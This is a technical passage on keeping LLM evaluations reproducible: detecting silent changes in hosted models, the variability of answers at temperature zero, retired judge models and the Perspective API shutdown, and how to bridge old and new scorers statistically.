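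But results from an open-weight model don't describe the strongest systems. This matters most for safety tests, because even a perfectly repeatable test of a weaker model would miss a dangerous capability that only the strongest model has. Open-weight results are also a poor guide to products whose behavior depends on a company's own tools and filters. An open-weight model provides useful evidence about general claims, such as that search helps research agents, but it can't show that the effect is equally large in a stronger model.

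A team can address part of this problem by testing an open-weight model as a baseline alongside the hosted model it cares about, using the same questions, search service and judge for both. Because the open-weight model's parameters stay fixed, a large change in its score suggests that something else in the test has changed.

Suppose the baseline answered 90 of the 200 questions correctly in the original test, or 45%. Six months later, the hosted agent's score has fallen from 62% to 55%. If the baseline still scores 45%, the pages, search service and judge probably haven't changed much, and the hosted model is the most likely cause. If the baseline has also fallen, to 40%, the test has probably become harder or broken in places.

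Missing pages alone could explain both the agent's seven-point drop and the baseline's five-point drop. Suppose 22 questions, or 11% of the test, have broken, that they were as hard as the others, and that both models now fail them. Each model loses 11% of its correct answers. The hosted agent falls from 124 correct to about 110, or 55%, and the baseline falls from 90 to about 80, or 40%. The agent loses two more points only because it had more correct answers to lose, so it would be a mistake to subtract the baseline's drop and attribute the remaining two points to the hosted model.

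Real results won't be this neat. A stronger agent may find a missing fact on another page when the baseline can't, so the drop in the baseline's score would overstate the damage. A judge model may become stricter about one model's writing style and not the other's. A very weak baseline would have few correct answers to lose, so its score would barely change when questions broke. The team should pick a baseline that gets a fair number of questions right and run it several times on each occasion, since a change of two points on this test is only four questions.

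After the hosted model retires, later researchers can also run the baseline beside a new hosted model and see whether the new model outperforms the baseline by a wider margin than the old one did.

All of this depends on the baseline staying the same. The team should download the parameters, run them on hardware it controls, and record the file checksums (short codes that change if a file changes), the software version and the numerical precision. If the team rents the baseline from a hosting company, that company can change or withdraw it as easily as the provider can with the model under test.

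## Detecting silent changes in a hosted model

A team can detect a silent change behind a pinned model name only by comparing the model's current answers with older ones. This is hard because a hosted model's answers vary even when nobody has changed the model.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. At temperature zero, the software should always take the token with the highest score.

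Rounding is the main reason that answers still vary. Each score is a sum of many small numbers, and a chip that keeps a limited number of digits can get a different total when it adds the numbers in a different order. For example, a chip that keeps four digits and adds 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 1000, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1001.

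The order of addition depends partly on how busy the server is. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the chip divides the work differently for different batch sizes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab showing that changes in batch size account for most of the variation on a single chip. Successive requests may also go to different kinds of hardware. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities it returned for the next token fluctuated around a steady average.

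Rounding can change which token a model writes only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the batch size, the number of chips or the chip version can change answers significantly. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because they write a long chain of thought before answering, so an early difference can grow over more text.

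In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have made the answers repeatable. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave consistent answers on every task. The invented agent's fall from 62% to 55% is smaller than the largest variation they saw, so it could have happened without any change to the model.

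A model's exact wording varies much more than its accuracy. In *Same Prompt, Different Answer* (2026), Rover, Siqueira and colleagues ran 4,104 experiments in which models summarized scientific abstracts or extracted facts from them. At temperature zero, hosted models repeated their own output word for word only 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models run on the researchers' own hardware. The differing answers nearly always meant the same thing, so most of this variation would not affect scores based on meaning.

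The gap between 22.1% and 95.6% is also partly due to differences between the models. The three local models were small and open-weight, while the hosted group included GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the hosted services received no seed, yet one of them, DeepSeek Chat, was the most repeatable hosted model, with 80% exact matches on extraction. Perplexity's Sonar had only 1% to 10%, probably in part because it searches the live web before answering. Agents with a search tool have the same problem.

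### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made the best-known claim that a hosted model had got worse in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March 2023 version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had damaged the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither was really checking. In their view, the study had shown a change in behaviour (what a model does with a particular prompt), not a loss of capability (what it is able to do). They objected similarly to the study's coding test. The June version put formatting marks around its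 code, and the harness tried to run the marks along with the code and recorded a failure even if the code was correct.

When Chen, Zaharia and Zou later used equal numbers of primes and composites, accuracy fell less, from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always answers "prime" would score 50% on that test, so the March version seems to have been doing better than guessing. The researchers attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to work step by step when told to, a change in behaviour that would matter to anyone whose prompts relied on that instruction.

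Chauvin and colleagues point out that OpenAI had openly released the two versions under different dated names, so the study is weak evidence of silent change.

In a more recent and longer study, *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) repeatedly asked four GPT models over 18 months to predict the band gaps of the same compounds, which determine how well the compounds conduct electricity. They measured how far each model's typical prediction error deviated from its own average. The largest deviation was 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a model they had trained further on this task, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

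Venugopal and colleagues attribute the 43% to a change in the GPT-4o endpoint on November 20, 2024. They call the update undocumented, but OpenAI released a new dated version of GPT-4o that day, so the jump may reflect an alias that switched to the new version. The smaller deviations are hard to interpret because they combine any real changes with ordinary variation, and the largest of many measurements tends to look big even when the model hasn't changed.

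### Why benchmark scores make a poor alarm

The obvious way to watch for changes is to run the same benchmark every so often, but small benchmarks can't detect moderate changes. Suppose a model's true accuracy falls from 60% to 55%. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If it treats the two runs as independent samples of questions, the number of questions it needs in each run is

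n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance, and 0.05 is the size of the drop. Because the formula squares the drop, detecting one half as large would take four times as many questions.

The invented test has only 200 questions, which gives it about a 17% chance of detecting a five-point fall. An 80% chance of detecting a larger fall, from 62% to 55%, would require about 770 questions. With 200 questions, the fall would have to be about 14 points to give the test that same 80% chance.

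The team can do better by pairing the runs, or comparing them question by question. Only the questions whose result flipped matter, because the many easy questions that were right both times and hard ones that were wrong both times don't contribute to a change in the score. Suppose 22 questions went from right to wrong and 8 went from wrong to right, taking the score from 124 to 110. If nothing had changed, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur only about 1.6% of the time, so the team would have good reason to think something had changed.

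The same fall could come from 44 flips one way and 30 the other. This is much weaker evidence, because a split that uneven would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Pairing therefore helps most when the model is consistent. If 15% of the questions flip, detecting a fall from 60% to 55% takes about 470 questions, instead of 1,530 without pairing. Running each question several times and comparing the averages helps further, because averaging removes some of the random flips.

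Frequent benchmark runs are also expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that tested five hosted models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

### Comparing answers instead of scores

A score records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Researchers have built more sensitive tests that compare the answers themselves. These tests send fixed prompts straight to the model, so search results and web pages can't affect the answers.

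Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect two sets of answers to the same prompts, for example one from March and one from September. They measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which both have the same token or character. They then calculate

average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the sets

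If both sets come from the same model, two answers from different sets should be about as similar as two from the same set, so the result should be close to zero. To see how large a result chance alone could produce, the researchers can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recalculate the result each time. If few of the shuffled results are as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

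The researchers tried the test on models they had altered by reducing the numerical precision or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the change. It was much worse at telling 32-bit from 16-bit precision.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published parameters. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and some services' answers were further from the real model's than a different model's would have been. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and its endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this connection and say they didn't share the work with any of the companies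 before publication.

These results compare a service with a published model, but the same method can compare a closed model's current answers with its earlier ones. This only works if the team collected the earlier answers at the time. The team in the invented example didn't, so it can no longer use this method to find out whether its model changed during the six months.

If a hosted model's weights can be downloaded, its answers can be compared with those of a local copy instead of with old answers from the service. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and others that takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the local copy, then checks how highly the local copy ranks the tokens in the service's answer. If the models match, the ranks should be evenly spread. The test would suit a team that normally uses a hosted version of its open-weight baseline but can occasionally run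 it locally.

### Cheaper tests that need only one token

Log-probability tracking uses the log probabilities that some services return for the 5 to 20 most likely next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token and save these numbers. For each token, they average the log probability over a set of earlier requests and over a set of later ones, then take the absolute difference between the two averages. The test statistic is the mean of these differences over all the tokens. The same kind of shuffling shows whether this mean is larger than chance would produce.

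They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. Some had been fine-tuned, or trained further on new examples. In others, the researchers had deleted some parameters or added random noise to them. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it had difficulty detecting LoRA, a lighter kind of fine-tuning that changes a model less.

A detector can be scored by how often it gives a higher reading to a changed model than to an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a benchmark of 100 algebra questions 0.878, and Model Equality Testing 0.670. Model Equality Testing scored low mainly because many of these changes were far smaller than those Gao and colleagues had used.

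The method's main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also make monitoring more expensive by requiring longer answers. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began requiring at least 16 tokens of output when called through OpenRouter, though not through OpenAI's own API.

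For services that hide their probabilities, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed B3IT, short for Black-Box Border Input Tracking. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie for first place. If one token's score leads another's by d, and only those two are in contention, the software picks the leader with probability

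1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature. With a tie, d is zero and each token comes up half the time. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of only 0.05 raises the leader's share from 50% to over 99%. A change to the model far too small to affect most answers can therefore turn a coin toss into a near certainty. The researchers prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change to the parameters becomes easier and easier to detect on a tied prompt and nearly impossible to detect on a prompt with a clear winner.

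Exact ties should almost never happen, but limited numerical precision makes them common. To find ties, B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check.

Three samples of one prompt wouldn't be enough on their own. When two outputs are tied at equal probability, all three samples match a quarter of the time (2 × (½)³), which looks the same as a broken tie. Spreading the requests over several prompts helps because the chance of this happening on all five is (¼)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

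B3IT works on most but not all services. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. On two others they couldn't see the first token at all, because the service hid the model's reasoning. The method also relies on a very low temperature, and the newest version of Anthropic's API no longer accepts a temperature setting.

The table compares running costs at the GPT-4.1 prices that both papers used. The last row is an estimate that assumes 15 input tokens and 5 output tokens per request.

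| Method | What the service must provide | Requests | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 1 an hour | $0.14 |
| B3IT | A very low temperature and a visible first token | 15 an hour | $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing | Ordinary answers | 25 an hour | $146 |
| Algebra benchmark | Ordinary answers | 100 an hour | $332 |
| Stability Monitor | Ordinary answers | 800 every four hours | About $180 |

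### Keeping watch over months

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, will raise more than one false alarm a day on average. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system designed to deal with this problem. It sends the endpoint 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Together, these lists form the endpoint's fingerprint. The system compares two fingerprints using energy distance, which is twice the average distance between answers in different fingerprints, minus the average distances within each.

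Stability Monitor compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline. It adds up the evidence from all the comparisons and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold, using a statistical method that stays valid no matter how often the results are checked. The newest fingerprint then becomes the baseline. Stability Monitor keeps using the same prompts, while B3IT may have to find new ones after each detected change.

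Leshin and colleagues tested the system by altering a model that they hosted themselves. They swapped the model family, upgraded the version, changed the software that runs the model and lowered the precision, and the system detected each change at the next hourly fingerprint. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, the system needed 18 fingerprints to detect the change. They don't report a false-alarm rate.

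An agent can also change in ways that short text prompts don't reveal, such as searching less often before it answers. *AgentProv* (2026) compares a model's tool choices rather than its text. It puts the model in a fixed set of situations, records which option it picks in each, and tests whether the frequencies have shifted. For the invented agent, the options could be to search again, open a page or answer.

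### What the monitors found

Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities on 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, a rate of almost one per endpoint per year. They set a high threshold for flagging a change, so they probably missed smaller ones. Thirty-four of the 37 were on open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

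These changes are only suspected because almost nobody would confirm them. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply to the researchers' questions. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably harmless, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. This suggests a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text.

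With B3IT, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One changed because Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters, on January 29, 2026. Together AI had announced this in its public changelog, but Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, still describes the redirection as silent for anyone with a running application. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model too, and the researchers suspect that the other two companies made a similar swap.

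Leshin and colleagues found large differences between companies serving the same model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, almost every fingerprint from DeepInfra's endpoint triggered a change event, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, never triggered one. In December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that an alert matched a real event. A machine had failed, and Parasail had moved the model to another hardware provider.

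### Faults that a provider's own tests missed

Providers don't always know that a model's behaviour has changed. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. According to InfoQ (2025), one bug sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in the worst hour. Another corrupted answers from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The third, a compiler fault, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic later added Opus 3 to the affected models in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

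The bugs overlapped and affected different platforms at different rates, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations missed the problem. Anthropic also said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. An evaluation run in those weeks would have mixed good and degraded answers under one pinned model name. If a bug affects 16% of requests and makes a quarter of those answers wrong, the score falls by at most four points, which is too little for a 200-question test to detect.

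Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code, its coding agent, perform worse. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm from that instruction, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test. By April 20, Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes.

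The API was unaffected throughout, so a probe that sent single tokens to it would have detected no change, even though anyone evaluating Claude Code would have been testing an altered product. Similarly, altered system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X three times in 2025. Probes therefore have to go through the same product as the evaluation. A probe made up of single, unconnected requests would also have missed the idle-session bug.

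### A schedule for the invented test

The team should start about a week before the evaluation. It should pick the cheapest method its service supports, record reference answers, and run the probe hourly to learn how much the readings vary between busy and quiet times. It should also collect 250 longer answers, ten for each of 25 prompts, for a fuller comparison later. All these requests should use the same account, region, host and settings as the evaluation. The judge model needs its own probe, because scoring services can also change silently, as Perspective API did when its owner retrained it.

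During the evaluation, the team should keep the hourly probe running and ask the 200 questions in random order. If the model changes partway through, the questions asked before and after the change will be of similar difficulty. After the last question, the team repeats the fuller comparison. From then until the provider retires the model, a daily probe and a monthly fuller comparison are enough for the team to tell later researchers roughly when any change took place.

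The team also needs to decide before the run what counts as an alarm. If the run takes two days and each hourly probe has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 48 checks is 38%. Requiring a second, fresh probe to fail as well lowers that chance to about 0.5%, provided the two fail independently.

### When the alarm sounds halfway through

Suppose a probe fails after the agent has answered 120 of the 200 questions. The team should pause the run, keep everything it has collected and repeat the probe at once with more samples. If the second probe is normal, the team can record the time and continue the evaluation. If it fails too, the team should look for causes on its own side, such as a software update or a new timeout setting. It should also compare the model name in recent responses with earlier ones, read the provider's status page and changelog, and ask the provider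 directly, since providers sometimes explain, as Parasail did.

Detecting a change doesn't show whether it affects the score. Gao and colleagues compared their measure with accuracy on a coding test and found only a moderate relationship, with differences in one accounting for about 39% of the variation in the other. For example, moving the model to a new chip might trigger a very sensitive probe without changing any grades.

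The team could rerun the first 120 questions on the changed model and compare each result with the original. However, if 15% of the results switch between correct and incorrect, that comparison would reliably detect only a fall of about ten percentage points or more, so finding no significant difference would not justify combining the two parts of the run.

If the change lasts, it is safer to rerun all 200 questions on the changed model. The team uses the new run for the main score and reports the 120 earlier answers separately as a partial result for the old behaviour. If the fault is temporary, the team can wait until the probe results return to normal, then repeat every question asked since the last normal reading. This includes questions the agent got right, because repeating only the ones it got wrong would inflate the score.

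Sometimes the team cannot restart the run because it has run out of money or the provider is about to retire the model. It should then publish two scores, one for the questions before the alarm and one for those after, with the time of the alarm and the probe readings. The team should decide all of this before the run, because once it has seen both scores it will be tempted to find reasons to keep the better one.

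## Keeping the scorer constant

A change to the scorer affects every later score, including those of models that haven't changed, while a change to the model under test requires only one new result. If the judge in the invented test became stricter in March, the scores of both the agent and the open-weight baseline would fall, even though the team keeps the baseline's parameters on its own disk. A model tested in April would look worse than an equally good one tested in February.

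A change of scorer is often easier to fix, though, because a team that has kept the answers can grade them all again with one scorer, even after the provider has retired the models that produced them.

### Perspective API

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that has rated the toxicity of text since 2017. A user sends a short text and gets back a score between 0 and 1, and researchers usually count anything above 0.5 as toxic. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. News sites used the service to moderate comments, and researchers soon adopted it too. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 61 used it to help evaluate language models, and 29 used it to filter the models' training text.

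Much of that evaluation work used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the Perspective scale and split each sentence in two. A tester gives a model the first half, and Perspective scores the model's continuation. HELM, a Stanford University benchmark that keeps adding new models, includes a version of this test with 1,000 of the prompts.

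Jigsaw retrained the classifier without letting users request a specific version. It announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce them all. The same sentence could therefore get different scores in 2020 and 2023.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by sending RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores dated from before September 2020, back to the service in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The paper reports a 49% drop in toxic prompts, but its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. The number of full sentences in the most toxic quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to about 5,200.

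They then rescored the stored answers of the 37 models in HELM, which was only about six months old. On HELM's main toxicity measure, 13 models' scores changed, which caused 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, though its answers were unchanged. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, kept the same score but fell three places because other models' scores had improved.

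The retraining also affected comparisons between methods. UDDIA, a technique for making models less toxic, had been published only a few months earlier. Its creators had taken the results for competing techniques from a 2021 paper instead of rescoring them. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the answers with the same classifier, UDDIA's average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it looked more toxic relative to its competitors than before.

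RealToxicityPrompts has a further problem because Perspective scored both the prompts and the models' answers. Researchers often reused the 2020 scores to decide which prompts were toxic, then scored new answers with the current classifier. Their "toxic" group therefore contained thousands of prompts that the current classifier scored as non-toxic, which made the models look less toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, the models' measured toxicity rose.

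### What stored scores can rescue

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February, but anyone who already has access can still score stored answers before the closing date. They should record the scoring date and threshold, and run a replacement classifier on the same answers.

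Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. With stored scores like these, a researcher can recalculate a published figure or see whether a different threshold would have changed it. The researcher can also compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts after the service has closed.

Once Perspective shuts down, nobody can get a score for a text it hasn't already scored. Researchers can't add a model released in 2027 to the old toxicity rankings, because its answers will be new. Scores collected in 2026 also can't show what the 2020 classifier would have returned for the same texts.

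The release contains record identifiers and scores but not the texts, partly because of the datasets' licences. Users have to fetch the texts from the original datasets, some of which contain only identifiers for social media posts. If a post has disappeared, its score is of little use for testing a replacement scorer.

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor. The five technical requirements are citable versions, a clear statement of what the tool measures, the use of context, scores that reflect how far people agree, and separate validation for each language. The five governance requirements are independence from vendors and from the systems being tested, openness to outside audit, a role for affected communities, regular audits with published results, and funding from several institutions.

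They found no existing classifier that meets even the first two requirements together. OpenAI's moderation service is available only under an alias, `omni-moderation-latest`, so the model behind it could change, as Perspective did. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers seven languages to Perspective's eighteen and was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Users of open-weight safety models such as Llama Guard write their own definition of harmful content in a prompt, which they then have to keep fixed.

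If a team only needs its scores to stay comparable, keeping the same classifier matters more than meeting all ten requirements. Detoxify may be a flawed measure of toxicity, but a team can store a copy so that its flaws stay the same. It still won't reproduce Perspective's scores. For example, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a classifier that processes whole answers may score long ones differently for that reason alone.

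### Judges that providers have retired

Judge models have the same problem, and their providers replace them much more often. AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used test of instruction following, used one version of GPT-4 Turbo, `gpt-4-1106-preview`, to write baseline answers to 805 instructions, and uses the same version to judge whether a new model's answers are better. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* reported that OpenAI had shut the model off on March 26, 2026, and by November 18 it no longer appeared on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns.

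Losing the baseline model does little harm because its 805 answers are public. Losing the judge is more serious because nobody can now give a new model a score strictly comparable with the published ones. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity through its sales team.

*CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) looked at what happens when researchers replace a retired judge. It repeated three benchmarks that test how well models respond to people seeking mental health support. One was *MentalChat16K* (2025), which had used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.0 to rate answers from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, such as empathy and safety. Both judges had been retired, so *CARE-MH* used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro instead.

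They present the shifts only in a chart, but comparing the two papers' results shows how large the shifts are. The table gives the average across the seven qualities for three of the models the judges graded.

| Graded model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 | Change | Gemini Pro 1.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 2.45 | 2.56 | +0.1 | 5.59 | 2.15 | −3.4 |
| Mistral-V0.1 | 5.68 | 4.65 | −1.0 | 6.95 | 4.26 | −2.7 |
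| Mistral-Instruct-V0.2 | 7.94 | 7.36 | −0.6 | 8.04 | 7.53 | −0.5 |

With the new Gemini judge, scores fell by half a point for the best of these models and by more than three points for the worst. The shift also depended on the quality being rated. Mistral-V0.1's score for active listening fell from 7.20 to 2.71 under Gemini, while its score for open-mindedness fell only from 7.31 to 6.95. The three models still ranked in the same order under both pairs of judges.

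Sprigler and colleagues say the old and new judges graded identical answers, but this is doubtful because they list the settings they used to generate answers for this benchmark and mention that six of the 2,000 generations failed. If they generated new answers, some of the shift could come from the answers and not the judges. New answers probably don't explain the largest shift, because the GPT judges gave LLaMA2 about the same score both times.

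The replacements haven't lasted long either. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 in January, and Google already redirects requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so anyone who wants to repeat the 2026 study will soon need a third pair of judges.

A change of judge can also reverse a conclusion. *MentalChat16K* compared models trained on artificial conversations with models trained on real interviews. For all seven base models, GPT-4 Turbo gave its highest active-listening score to the version trained on artificial conversations, while Gemini Pro gave its highest, sometimes tied, to the version trained on interviews. The artificial conversations came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers suspected that GPT-4 Turbo favoured text from a related model. If they had used only one judge and its provider had then retired it, repeating the evaluation with the other would have contradicted their finding about which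 data worked better.

### Newer judges aren't always stricter

A newer judge model can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces, which makes the change harder to plan for. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and the average score changed in every pair. Going from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 raised it by 45 points, and going from 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133. The other three changes were +125, −71 and −19.

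The usual check on a judge, its correlation with human scores, does little to reveal this. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on average. Correlation measures whether a judge puts essays in roughly the same order as people do, so taking 100 points off every essay would not change a judge's correlation.

Upgrades don't reliably make judges more accurate either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successively larger Qwen3 models and successive MiniMax releases. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next larger one gave a robust improvement.

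Sometimes a new version of a model stops working as a judge for a particular task. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score machine learning research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different and relevant explanation for each one, so someone who read a few might not have noticed. The same model could still tell good work from bad in code reviews, so a team has to test a judge on the kind of task it will score.

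### Simulated users

Some evaluations use a language model to play the person an agent is helping. In τ-bench, for example, the simulated user may be a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase. Replacing this model causes more trouble than replacing a judge, because it changes the conversation. If the old simulated user waited for the agent to ask for its booking number and the new one gives it straight away, the agent's task has become easier.

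To solve this problem, the team has to run new conversations with both simulated users, using the same agent and tasks, while all three models are still available. Stored conversations aren't enough because they contain only the agent's replies to the old user. The team should repeat each task several times because two conversations can diverge after the first message. An open-weight simulated user avoids the deadline if it follows its instructions reliably.

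### A bridging run on the invented test

Suppose the provider announces that it will retire the judge in the invented test, and the team has found a possible replacement. While both judges are available, the team can have them grade the same 200 stored answers.

The team keeps the questions, reference answers, stored answers and grading prompt the same, so that only the judge changes. It then has the old judge grade all the answers again. The old judge originally passed 124 answers and now passes 120. This difference could be ordinary variation or a silent change to the judge, so the team repeats the grading to see how many grades flip between runs. It uses the new total of 120 for the comparison with the new judge, because that total shows how the old judge behaves now.

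The new judge then grades the same answers without seeing the old grades, and passes 108.

| | New judge passes | New judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge passes | 104 | 16 | 120 |
| Old judge fails | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

The score drops from 60% to 54%, a shift of six points, although the answers are the same. The judges disagree about 20 answers. McNemar's test measures how far the split, 16 to 4, is from the even one expected of equally strict judges:

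(16 − 4)² ÷ (16 + 4) = 144 ÷ 20 = 7.2

If the two judges were equally strict, a difference at least this large would occur about 0.7% of the time (p ≈ 0.007). An exact calculation, which is safer with so few disagreements, gives 1.2%. The new judge is therefore very likely to be stricter, but the size of the shift is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10 points.

The test doesn't show which judge is right. To find out, people should grade the 20 disputed answers without knowing which judge passed them. They should also check some of the other 180, because both judges could be making the same mistakes.

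If the team adopts the new judge, it can best keep its results comparable by regrading every earlier model's stored answers and publishing both sets of scores. Pozzobon and colleagues similarly recommend that maintainers rescore a fixed control set each time they add a model to a benchmark and, if the control set's scores have changed, rescore all the earlier models too. If maintainers can't rescore a model, the paper recommends marking its result as outdated or removing it.

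The number of answers needed depends on the grading scale. In Sunkavalli's study, having both versions grade the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100. Pass-or-fail grades contain less information, so they require more answers. In the invented test, the judges disagree about one answer in ten, so a run with 20 answers would produce only about two disagreements, too few to show anything.

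Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 grading calls before adopting a new judge, on a fixed set of weak and strong examples. If the new judge gives more than half of them the same score, or barely separates the weak from the strong, the team should reject it. If switching judges changes the ranking more than having one judge grade twice does, the team should regrade everything or keep the old judge. If only the general level of the scores has shifted, a correction may be enough. Zhang and Yang chose their exact cut-offs partly by convention and after seeing some of their data, so other teams should treat them as a starting point.

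### Why adding six points may not work

If nobody kept the old answers, a team needs a correction to compare a new model with an old score. If the new model scores 70% with the new judge, the obvious correction is to add the six points and report 76% on the old scale.

Even the team's own table doesn't support this. The old judge passed 104 of the 108 answers that the new judge passed, and 16 of the 92 that it failed. The newer model has 140 passes and 60 fails. If the same proportions hold, the old judge would pass

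140 × 104/108 + 60 × 16/92 ≈ 145

of its answers, or about 73%. The correction is smaller because the newer model has fewer failed answers for the old judge to rescue.

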